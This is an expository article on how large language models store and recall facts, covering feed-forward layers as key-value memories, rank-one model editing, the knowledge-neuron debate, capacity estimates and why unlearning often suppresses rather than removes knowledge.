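# How large language models store and process information, and what unlearning shows about it

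## What it means for a language model to store a fact

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and it picks up many facts from the very large amounts of writing it is trained on. Unlearning is further training or editing meant to make the model lose chosen knowledge, such as someone's private details or a copyrighted book, and keep the rest. The removal is often incomplete, and a model that fails a test on the subject afterward can still hold most of what it knew. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found that at least 88% of the earlier accuracy could be recovered for facts from the original training. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) found the same mismatch between what models output and what remained accessible inside them across 398 checkpoints (saved versions of models) and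 eight unlearning methods.

Training adjusts billions of numbers in a language model until its predictions improve, and no one enters facts by hand. Whatever the model has learned must be stored in those numbers, and how it is stored limits what unlearning can do. If a fact depends on a few identifiable numbers, an engineer could in principle change those and leave everything else alone. But if it depends on many numbers that also serve other facts, there may be no way to remove it without affecting the others.

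### From prompt to answer

A language model can complete the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split the text into tokens (common words or fragments of words). "Eiffel" may become two or three tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This vector starts the *residual stream* at that position, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The model must eventually predict "Paris" from the stream at the last word, "of", which at first represents only that word.

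The streams then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model. Each layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information between positions: over "of", it gives every earlier position a weight and adds in a weighted mix of what their streams contain, so that material from "Eiffel Tower" can arrive where the answer must come out. The *feed-forward layer*, also called the MLP, processes every position separately. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, write the whole step as a sum. In slightly simplified form, with $x^{\ell}$ for the stream entering layer $\ell$,

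$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + A^{\ell} + M^{\ell}, \qquad M^{\ell} = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x^{\ell}).$$

$A^{\ell}$ is what attention adds and $M^{\ell}$ what the feed-forward layer adds. The index $i$ runs over *neurons*. Each neuron compares the stream with its own input vector $k_i$, turns the match into a single number $m_i$ through a simple function $f$, and adds its fixed output vector $v_i$ scaled by that number. (In most models the feed-forward layer reads the stream after attention has added to it, with some rescaling in between. The formula leaves this out.)

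The vectors $k_i$ and $v_i$ are *weights*, which are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. The stream and the numbers $m_i$ are *activations*, which the model computes anew for each input. A fact that the model can recall from one prompt to the next must be stored in the weights, although most of what researchers can observe while the model runs is activations.

After the last layer, the model compares the stream over "of" with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. If, to use invented numbers, "Paris" scores 9, "Rome" 6 and "London" 5, and we ignore all other tokens, "Paris" gets about 94% and "Rome" 5%. If we then lower the score of "Paris" by 4 at the last step, "Rome" rises to 58% and "Paris" falls to 21%, so the top answer is now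 wrong even though nothing in the earlier layers has changed.

### Holding, reaching and expressing

Saying that a language model "knows" a fact can mean three different things. The model *holds* the fact if its weights contain the information. It *reaches* the fact, for a given input, if its computation brings that information into the activations. It *expresses* the fact if the answer appears in its output. A model that refuses to answer may well have reached the answer without expressing it.

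Models that have never been through unlearning already show the gap between holding and reaching. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of the band Oasis, whose first gig was at the Boardwalk club. A model may answer correctly where Oasis first played and fail on the question of which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. They built a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and put it to 13 models, with eight responses to each question. If $g(q)$ is the share of gradable responses to question $q$ that are correct, their two definitions are

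$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for some } q \in E_f, \qquad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for all } q \in Q_f.$$

$E_f$ contains two easy tasks, in which the model sees the original passage up to the answer and has to complete it or answer a question about it. $Q_f$ contains four questions asked without the passage, two in the original direction and two reversed.

By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95–98% of the facts, but they fail to recall a quarter to a third of them unless they first generate intermediate reasoning. Such reasoning recovers 40–65% of the facts that a model encodes but cannot recall directly. Encoding rates for popular and obscure facts differ by only a few percentage points, while recall rates often differ by more than 25. Models do badly on reversed questions when they must produce the answer, but when they pick it from a list, they do no worse on reversed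 questions than on direct ones.

Some of the gap comes from the definitions, since passing one task out of two is easier than passing four out of four. But that would not explain why performance is so much worse on obscure facts and reversed questions than on the rest. The design can't separate reaching a fact from expressing it, because it uses only the model's answers. Separating them requires looking at the model's internal computations. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared the factual knowledge measurable in those computations with the knowledge in the model's outputs, and found more in the computations. In the extreme case, the internal measure ranked the right answer above every wrong one, yet the model was unlikely to generate it even once in repeated sampling.

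So a wrong answer is weak evidence that the weights lack the fact. This holds before anyone has tried to remove anything.

### What "the fact is here" can mean

*Localised storage* means that a piece of knowledge depends on a small, identifiable set of components. *Distributed storage* means that it depends on many components, each of which is also used for other knowledge. Unlearning researchers start from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues treat it as established that the feed-forward output vectors contain the facts, while Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, treat it as established that knowledge is spread and entangled across the weights rather than held in identifiable units. Both could be right at different scales, since a fact might depend mostly on feed-forward layers and still be spread over thousands of neurons within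 them.

To get further, the claim that a fact is "here" needs a test, and there are at least three.

To test for *necessity*, researchers switch the part off, for instance by setting the activations of some neurons to zero. If the model can no longer complete the sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the part was necessary for recall.

The test of *sufficiency* starts with a model that fails, restores one part to its earlier state, and checks whether the answer returns. Hong and colleagues ran this test on two unlearned models of about seven billion weights each, scoring recovery from 0 (none) to 1 (the original output fully restored). Recovery was below 0.001 when they restored the output vectors $v_i$, whichever layers they chose, but 0.8 or more when they restored the activations $m_i$ in just the last two or three layers.

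The experiment located the difference between the model before unlearning and the model after. The second figure can't mean that the facts are stored in the activations of the last layers, because activations do not outlast the prompt. Restoring the old output vectors did nothing because unlearning had barely changed them, so a restoration test cannot show whether those vectors hold the facts.

*Editability*, the most demanding test, requires that changing the part changes only this fact. For example, the model should then place the Eiffel Tower in Rome but keep the Louvre in Paris. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the results of unlearning depend heavily on which layer is changed. Unlearning at layer 2 severely damaged knowledge that was supposed to stay, with recall in Hindi falling from 30.05% to 3.47%. Changes in deep layers left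 the target knowledge in place. At layers 9 and 16, recall of the target knowledge fell to 1.50% in English and 1.18% in Hindi, while other knowledge largely survived. These recall figures come from the "logit lens", a method that applies the model's final output step to the stream at an intermediate layer. A reading near zero means that the answer no longer shows up in the activations in that form. The paper treats this as removal, but the measurement doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone.

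The three tests can disagree for ordinary reasons, such as redundancy. Suppose no rival city scores above 6, and two neurons each add 8 to the score of "Paris". Switching off either one leaves the answer as "Paris", so neither is necessary. Switching off both makes recall fail, but restoring either one brings it back, so each is sufficient. The necessity test therefore misses both neurons if they are switched off one at a time.

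Different facts can depend on the same component. An attention component that carries details of every landmark to the last position is necessary for recalling facts about both the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, so editing it would disturb both. An engineer could also adjust a late neuron that was previously inactive so that it makes the model answer "Rome" whenever the prompt concerns the Eiffel Tower. That edit might change one fact with little effect on others, even though the neuron played no part in the original recall.

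### Unlearning, suppression and removal

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual aim: to remove the influence of particular training data while preserving performance on the rest, without the expense of training again from scratch. In practice this takes two collections of text. The *forget set* stands for what the model should lose, the *retain set* for what it should keep. A common objective, in the form that Deeb and Roger use, is

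$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}.$$

Each term on the right is the ordinary training loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Training lowers $L$, so the minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, while the other term maintains its performance on the retain set. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Other methods replace only the forget term, for example with one that pushes the output towards equal probability for every token.

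The simplest forget term penalises the model for predicting the correct next word, which can damage knowledge other than the target. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) gives the example of a passage in which Harry Potter introduces himself with "My name is". Penalising "Harry" as the next word would damage the model's understanding of the phrase "my name is" and do little to make it forget the books.

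A deeper limitation is that both terms concern only predictions. A model can satisfy the forget term by losing the fact from its weights, or by something like the last-step change of score in the arithmetic above. The second kind of change is *suppression*, which stops knowledge from being expressed while the weights still hold it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes this in terms of information theory. The final output stage can reduce the information visible in the answers to a very small amount, but the amount left in the hidden activations depends only on the layers beneath and stays above zero whatever the output stage does.

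The natural standard for *removal* is a *never-trained model*, one that went through the same training without the forget set. Knowledge has been removed if it is no easier to recover from the unlearned model than from the never-trained one. Deeb and Roger offer a stricter formal definition. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but suppose it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead. If unlearning removes the date completely, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. In symbols, $I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$, meaning that the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ carry no information about the answer $Y$. This definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

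Storage should be defined by a model's weights rather than its outputs alone, because two models can agree in their outputs and differ in what their weights hold. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give probably the clearest demonstration in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model, of 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. In a relearning test, which measures how fast a lost ability returns with brief further training, the bilingual model picked up Korean much faster than the English-only model. A model that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean at about the English-only model's pace. The same pattern appeared with multiplication and division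 in place of Korean. These models are tiny, though, and a language is much bigger than a fact.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that none of the method families they reviewed produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. Unlearning may still do more than suppress information. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) moved step by step along a straight line from the original weights to the unlearned ones. Word-for-word reproduction of the target text faded early, and performance on questions about its content fell later. Suppression may be an early stage of a process that can change the model more deeply, though it is hard to tell from outputs how deep the change goes.

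An early and much-discussed attempt at unlearning shows most of these distinctions. In 2023 Eldan and Russinovich, both at Microsoft, tried to make Llama 2, a seven-billion-weight chat model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter books. Their stated aim was to make it behave like a model that had never been trained on the books. They listed about 1,500 expressions from the books with generic substitutes ("Skyball" for "Quidditch"), recorded what the model predicted for the substituted text, and trained it to make those predictions on the original text. They also lowered the score of any token that extra training on the books would have raised. The unlearning took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for the original training.

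It worked very well on their tests. The model's score for familiarity with the books, based on how it continued 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. After the words "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" as the next word fell from 22% to zero, and that of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. Scores on general benchmarks dropped by at most two or three points. The two researchers warned that such tests could miss knowledge that a determined questioner would find, and they released the model so that others could look for it.

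Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, confirmed that unlearning greatly reduced the model's familiarity score for Harry Potter. The score fell by 77% in their own run, and the drop carried over to prompts in Spanish and Russian. But the score is higher when the model's text is full of Harry Potter terms, which the training had discouraged. On trivia questions, the unlearned model did almost as well as the original when it only had to output "A" or "B", and slightly better when it had to write a short answer. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) also found, using a different test, that knowledge of the books had survived.

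Lynch and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to read the right answer off the model's activations. The classifiers did as well on the unlearned model as on the original for easy questions but slightly worse for hard ones, so some of the finer knowledge may have become less accessible. The training also unintentionally reduced the model's familiarity with four of the five neighbouring domains they checked, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films.

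## How feed-forward layers can hold associations

Feed-forward layers can store associations of the form "given this input, add that output". When one matrix holds two associations whose inputs overlap, deleting one can damage the other. This is one possible reason why unlearning Harry Potter also made a model less familiar with English mythology.

### Neurons as keys and values

One can read a feed-forward layer as a memory lookup, in which each neuron's input vector $k_i$ is a *key* that matches a certain pattern in the stream and its output vector $v_i$ is the *value* stored under that key. With the keys as the rows of a matrix $K$ and the values as the columns of a matrix $W$, a plain layer computes

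$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W f(Kx) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i.$$

The inventors of the transformer had already pointed out this reading in 2017, as *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) notes. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined what the keys and values contain in a model trained on Wikipedia articles, which had 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each. They sampled ten neurons per layer and collected the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25, and found at least one for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In the lower nine layers, the patterns mostly concerned wording, such as text ending in "substitutes". Patterns of meaning were more common in the higher layers, where one neuron responded to text about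 television shows.

The values fit this description less well. Geva and colleagues compared each output vector with the vocabulary, as the model does with the stream at its last step, and checked whether the top token was the word that had followed the neuron's strongest trigger. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers and matched for at most 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers, though that is far above chance (0.0004%). Lower layers may write their values in a form that only later layers can use, which this comparison would miss.

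Even if every neuron works as a key with a value, most of a layer's predictions come from many neurons together. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's output favoured a token that was not the top token of any single neuron. Many of the exceptions involved very common words such as "the" and "of".

Llama, Mistral and many other recent models use a *gated* layer, in which every neuron has two input vectors. In the form that Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, give for these models, rewritten neuron by neuron, the layer computes

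$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)\, v_i, \qquad f(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With this choice of $f$, the layer is called SwiGLU. Suppose $k_i \cdot x = 3$, which makes the first factor about 2.9. If $u_i \cdot x = 2$, the neuron adds $5.7\,v_i$, and if $u_i \cdot x = -1$, it subtracts $2.9\,v_i$. The same neuron can therefore raise the score of an answer in some contexts and lower it in others, and its response depends on two patterns, $k_i$ and $u_i$. The output is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors, so what follows about the output matrix $W$ applies to both kinds of layer.

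### Many associations in one matrix

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the whole list of neuron activations in a layer as one key. When a model reads "Eiffel Tower", many neurons in the layer become active to different degrees, and their activations form a vector $k$ with one entry per neuron. The output matrix $W$ turns this key into a value, $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to the stream. From here on, $k_1$, $k_2$ and so on stand for these activation patterns, one for each stored association, rather than for the input vectors of single neurons.

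Suppose the layer should return $v_j$ whenever it receives $k_j$. The simplest matrix that might do this is a sum of outer products,

$$W = \sum_j v_j k_j^\top,$$

where $v k^\top$ is the matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is $v_a k_b$. If all keys have length 1, multiplying by one of them gives

$$W k_i = v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (k_j \cdot k_i)\, v_j.$$

When the keys are at right angles to each other, the last sum is zero and recall is exact. Otherwise, every overlapping key adds some of its value to the result. A matrix like this is called a *linear associative memory*. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives an example that stores word pairs. Each term links the vector of one token to the vector of a token that may come next, weighted by the logarithm of the probability that it does. Recall works because the token vectors are nearly at right angles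 to each other.

Training also builds matrices out of outer products. Each step of gradient descent on a single input $x$ changes $W$ by $-\eta\, g x^\top$, where $g$ measures how the loss depends on the layer's output and $\eta$ is the step size. The trained matrix is the starting matrix plus the sum of all these changes. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* uses this sum to write any linear layer as a function of its training data. Each term, however, is a correction from an individual training example. A fact that appeared a thousand times contributed to at least a thousand terms, which also contain whatever else the model learned from those sentences.

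*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) points out that any matrix can serve as an associative memory, then tries the same editing method on several matrices in Mamba, a language model with a different design from the transformer. The algebra shows only what a matrix could store, and experiments are needed to find out whether a particular matrix stores facts about the Eiffel Tower.

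### Deleting one of two associations

Consider two associations in two dimensions, with keys $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both keys have length 1, and their overlap is $k_1 \cdot k_2 = 0.6$. The plain sum $v_1 k_1^\top + v_2 k_2^\top$ would return $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$ for the first key. Exact recall needs adjusted keys:

$$W = v_1\,(1, -0.75) + v_2\,(0, 1.25).$$

Multiplying the row $(1, -0.75)$ by $k_1$ gives 1, and multiplying it by $k_2$ gives $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. The other row gives 0 and 1. This matrix therefore returns $v_1$ for $k_1$ and $v_2$ for $k_2$.

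Now an engineer wants to erase $v_1$, so that $k_1$ returns zero. The smallest change that does this, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is to subtract $v_1 k_1^\top$. Any further change would have to act at right angles to $k_1$, where it would add to the size without helping. But the second answer changes as well:

$$(W - v_1 k_1^\top)\,k_2 = v_2 - 0.6\,v_1.$$

How much this matters depends on the second fact. Let $k_1$ be the key for the Eiffel Tower and $v_1$ a push towards "Paris". If $k_2$ is the key for the Colosseum and $v_2$ pushes towards "Rome", the edit lowers the score of "Paris" for the Colosseum. That answer was wrong anyway, so a test would probably show no damage. If $k_2$ is the key for the Louvre, $v_2$ equals $v_1$, so the Louvre keeps only 40% of its push towards "Paris".

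To protect $k_2$, the engineer has to change $W$ only along the direction at right angles to it, $(0.8, -0.6)$. The first key has a component of 0.8 in that direction, so the change must be $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times as large to cancel $v_1$. The engineer therefore subtracts $1.25\,v_1\,(0.8, -0.6) = v_1\,(1, -0.75)$. This is the first term of $W$, so subtracting it removes the first association and leaves the second intact.

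For two keys of length 1 with overlap $c$, the protected change is larger than the smallest one by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}.$$

The factor is 1.25 at an overlap of 0.6 and about 3.2 at 0.95, so separating facts with very similar keys takes the largest changes. A larger change can do more damage elsewhere. For a third input along $(0.8, -0.6)$, the smallest change shifts the output by $0.8\,v_1$, whereas the change that protects the second input shifts it by $1.25\,v_1$. In two dimensions, no change can alter the output for the first input while preserving the outputs for both of the others. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but it has to handle far more inputs than that.

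Clean deletion therefore requires knowing which other keys to protect. An engineer who has only $k_1$ and $v_1$ can compute the smallest change but not the clean one, because the row $(1, -0.75)$ also depends on $k_2$. In unlearning, this information has to come from the retain set. An association that the retain set does not cover may survive, but the training objective does not ensure it.

### The ROME edit

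Meng and colleagues applied the same algebra to real layers in a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which is designed to replace one answer with another, for instance to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. If $k_*$ is the key for the subject and $v_*$ is the new value, ROME solves for the matrix $\hat W$ that satisfies $\hat W k_* = v_*$ while disturbing the existing associations as little as possible.

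To derive it, put all existing keys into the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values into the columns of $V$ (this $K$ is unrelated to the matrix of neuron input vectors above). Assume that $W$ is already the best fit to them, in the sense of the smallest total squared error. Then $WC = VK^\top$, where $C = KK^\top$. Adding the requirement $\hat W k_* = v_*$ changes this condition to $\hat W C = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$, with an unknown vector $\Lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier). Subtracting one equation from the other gives

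$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The second formula follows from substituting $k_*$ into the first and requiring the result to be $v_*$. The change is called "rank-one" because it is a single outer product.

The formula accounts for the other keys through $C$. In the two-key example, $C^{-1}k_1$ is $(1, -0.75)$, and setting $v_* = 0$ gives exactly the protected deletion. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix gives the smallest change, which damages the second answer.

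Nobody has the list of keys that a real model learned, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. The method sums errors over that sample, so it protects common patterns more than rare ones. For $k_*$, they placed various short random openings before the subject's name and averaged the activations at the name's last token. To find $v_*$, they used a gradient search for an output that makes the model give the new answer but still continue "Space Needle is a" much as before. They edited a middle layer, where causal tracing (restoring activations one by one to see which matter) had shown the strongest effects.

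They tested ROME in 2022 on GPT-2 XL, a model of 1.5 billion weights, with 7,500 false statements. After the edit, the new answer was more probable than the true one in 100% of cases with the original wording and in 96.4% with paraphrases. For similar subjects that shared the true answer, that answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary further training of one layer scored 100% and 87.9% on the first two measures but only 40.4% on the third. So the estimate of $C$ seems to protect similar subjects fairly well, at least for one edit at a time. The result shows that a middle layer can take on a new association, but not that the old one was stored there.

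### How much the weights can hold

Overlap would be less of a problem if every association could have a direction to itself. Models store too much for that, and a rough calculation shows how they can. A matrix with $d$ input dimensions can return arbitrary values exactly for at most $d$ keys, but a language model only needs the right answer to score highest. Suppose $n$ keys and their values all point in random directions in $d$ dimensions, and $W$ is the plain sum of their outer products. The right answer then scores about 1, while interference from the other associations has a typical size of $\sqrt{n}/d$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the interference is only 0.1, although there are ten associations for every dimension. (This packing of more items than dimensions is an example of superposition.)

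Interference stays small as long as $n$ is well below $d^2$, the number of weights in the matrix, so capacity should grow roughly in proportion to that number. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) develops a theory of factual recall on this basis, modeling both attention and feed-forward weights as associative memories. It cites Allen-Zhu and Li, who measured near-linear growth in capacity, consistent with this prediction.

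Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million weights from scratch on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, drawn at random from fixed lists. The lengths of the lists determine how much information each detail carries. One university out of 300 is worth $\log_2 300 \approx 8.2$ bits, and each person's details come to about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. A model counts as storing all of these bits if it gives every detail with certainty, and fewer if it is less certain. When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models held at least 2 bits per weight, and none held more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, the best models held at least 1 bit per weight.

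By that measure, a model with seven billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the content of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. Capacity is lower with real training text, which includes useless material. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain nothing to learn except the strings themselves, and measured how far the trained models could compress them. For example, a token drawn at random from 1,024 possibilities takes 10 bits to encode. If the trained model gives that token a probability of one in four, encoding it takes only 2 bits, so the model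 must store the other 8. They added up these savings across each dataset and used larger datasets until the total stopped growing. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

The two figures differ partly because Morris and colleagues counted every bit by which a model could shorten its training data, including partial guesses, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and personal details. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn the sentences around those details, which came in many wordings. Their measure is closer to what people usually mean by knowing a fact, since the models could also answer questions about the details after some further training. Training length also matters, as the drop from 2 bits to 1 shows.

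*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight and uses factual knowledge to estimate the size of models whose weights are not public. But measurements can fall outside this range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to data with random labels and got about 0.78 bits per weight.

None of these figures shows where a fact is stored. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding each weight from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced capacity. A model at its peak therefore holds 2 bits of facts per 8-bit weight, and they infer that knowledge must be packed tightly across all layers. They also trained models without feed-forward layers. These held as much per weight as the others when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but at least a third less when each appeared 100 times. Attention weights can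 evidently store facts when a model has no feed-forward layers, but this result doesn't show how much they store in a model that has both kinds of layer.

### The knowledge-neuron dispute

Storage this dense is hard to square with the idea that a fact has a few neurons of its own. That idea comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, who studied BERT, an early model trained to fill in missing words. Given a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, they scored each neuron by

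$$\mathrm{Attr}(i) = \bar m_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar m_i)}{\partial m_i}\, d\alpha,$$

where $\bar m_i$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(m)$ is the probability of the correct answer when its activation is $m$ instead. As written, the integral equals $P(\bar m_i) - P(0)$, the loss of probability from switching off that one neuron. This is a necessity test, and it can miss neurons that back each other up.

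For each fact, they kept the neurons that scored highly across most of about nine differently worded prompts, which left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. This number partly reflects the method, because they adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five. Pairs of facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared an average of 0.09 neurons, while pairs about the same relation shared 1.23.

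Each neuron still can't belong to just one fact. At an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, the dataset's 27,738 facts would need about 114,600 neurons if none were shared. BERT has 36,864, so there are roughly three facts per neuron. A neuron's 1,536 input and output weights could hold nearly 200 birth dates at 2 bits per weight.

Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to the most active neurons had almost no effect. Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by rewriting the output vectors of each fact's neurons. The intended new answer ranked first in 34% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons.

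Of their experiments, the attempt at erasure is the closest to unlearning. For each of four relations that often involve personal information, they set the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero. For places of work, the model's *perplexity* (roughly, the number of equally likely words it is choosing between) rose from 58 to 140, while perplexity on other relations rose by 10%. For places of birth, it rose from 1,450 to 2,996, but the high starting value shows that the model had little knowledge of birthplaces before the erasure.

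In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) objected that the method finds word patterns. They applied it to grammar, using sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun. It picked out one neuron for the singular and another for the plural, in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts. Switching off the plural neuron made "these" and "those" less likely, along with "both" and "several", which had not been used to find the neuron. It also made "scattered" less likely, although that word is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") and is just more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks how often words occur together and doesn't encode the grammatical rule.

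The effects were also weak. Switching off the neurons changed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, the same paper cites earlier tests in which edits of this kind succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Meng and colleagues had also found weak effects in 2022. On their 7,500 false statements, knowledge-neuron edits raised the share of cases in which the model gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one from 22.2% to 28.7%.

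ROME is much more reliable on the wording it targets, but Niu and colleagues found that its edits often failed to carry over to other wordings. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made it say people with a toothache should see a lawyer, it still said people with "tooth pain" should see a dentist. Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers store patterns for producing words, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

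Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The finding that grammar has its own neurons is not evidence against facts having them too. Meng and colleagues had themselves reported the failure on reversed statements, and Calderon and colleagues found that unedited models also do badly when they must produce the answer to a reversed question. The failure may simply reflect how models hold facts, with a separate association for each direction. Other researchers have continued to use the method. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extended it to models that also process images, and found that a different way of selecting neurons suppressed the target knowledge better than an earlier one. This partly answers the objection about weak effects, but not the one about word patterns.

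The "tooth pain" case is the hardest to dismiss, and the associative-memory account suggests why it happens. "Toothache" and "tooth pain" produce different keys, and an edit to one affects the other only to the extent that the keys overlap. This overlap also causes edits to damage neighbouring facts. To delete a fact completely, an engineer would have to change the output for every key that expresses it and protect every nearby key that doesn't, but the matrix doesn't mark which keys express the fact.

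## How a fact is recalled across the layers

To recall a fact, a model must get the right input to the stored association and then move the output to the position where it produces the answer. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the company's name comes several words before the position where the model must produce "Apple". Recall therefore involves many layers and at least two positions, and unlearning could interrupt it at any of them.

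### Three steps from subject to answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) divide recall into three steps. First, early feed-forward layers, acting as key-value memories, add many attributes of the subject to the stream at the last token of the subject's name. Second, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the final position. Third, attention at the final position retrieves the attribute that fits the relation from the enriched subject. They tested these steps on GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers, six billion weights), using about 1,200 facts per model that it recalled correctly.

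Only attention moves information between positions, so researchers could test this movement by blocking attention. Setting an attention score to $-\infty$ before the softmax makes its weight exactly zero. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked at one layer could otherwise cross at the next. Blocking the final position from attending to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking it from attending to the other words lowered the probability by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject, whichever comes first in the sentence.

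"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" applied the logit lens to the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Iron Man, the list at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The paper then measured what share of the 50 appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% for the average of the name's initial token vectors. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at that position reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs in the same way reduced it by less than 30%. The measure is crude, since a word that occurs near "Iron Man" in Wikipedia isn't necessarily a fact about him, but the difference between the two interventions is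 large.

To test the last step, extraction of the answer, Geva and colleagues checked whether the vector that attention adds at the final position had the model's answer as its top token. In GPT-2 XL this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the facts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The attention figure fell to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject and to 31.5% when they blocked attention to the other words. The answer ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's own stream, so attention did more than copy the top candidate from there. When they gave attention the subject's stream from an early layer, before enrichment, extraction fell by up to half.

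Attention weights themselves seem to hold some facts. An attention layer consists of several *heads*, each with its own weighting of earlier positions and its own matrices that determine what it copies from them. In 30.2% of the successful extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the matrices of a single head linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads did this, and the head with the most links contained hundreds. An unlearning method that changes only feed-forward layers would leave these links in place.

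The roles of attention and feed-forward layers in recall also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-type models, but found that attention mattered more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

### Many weak contributions

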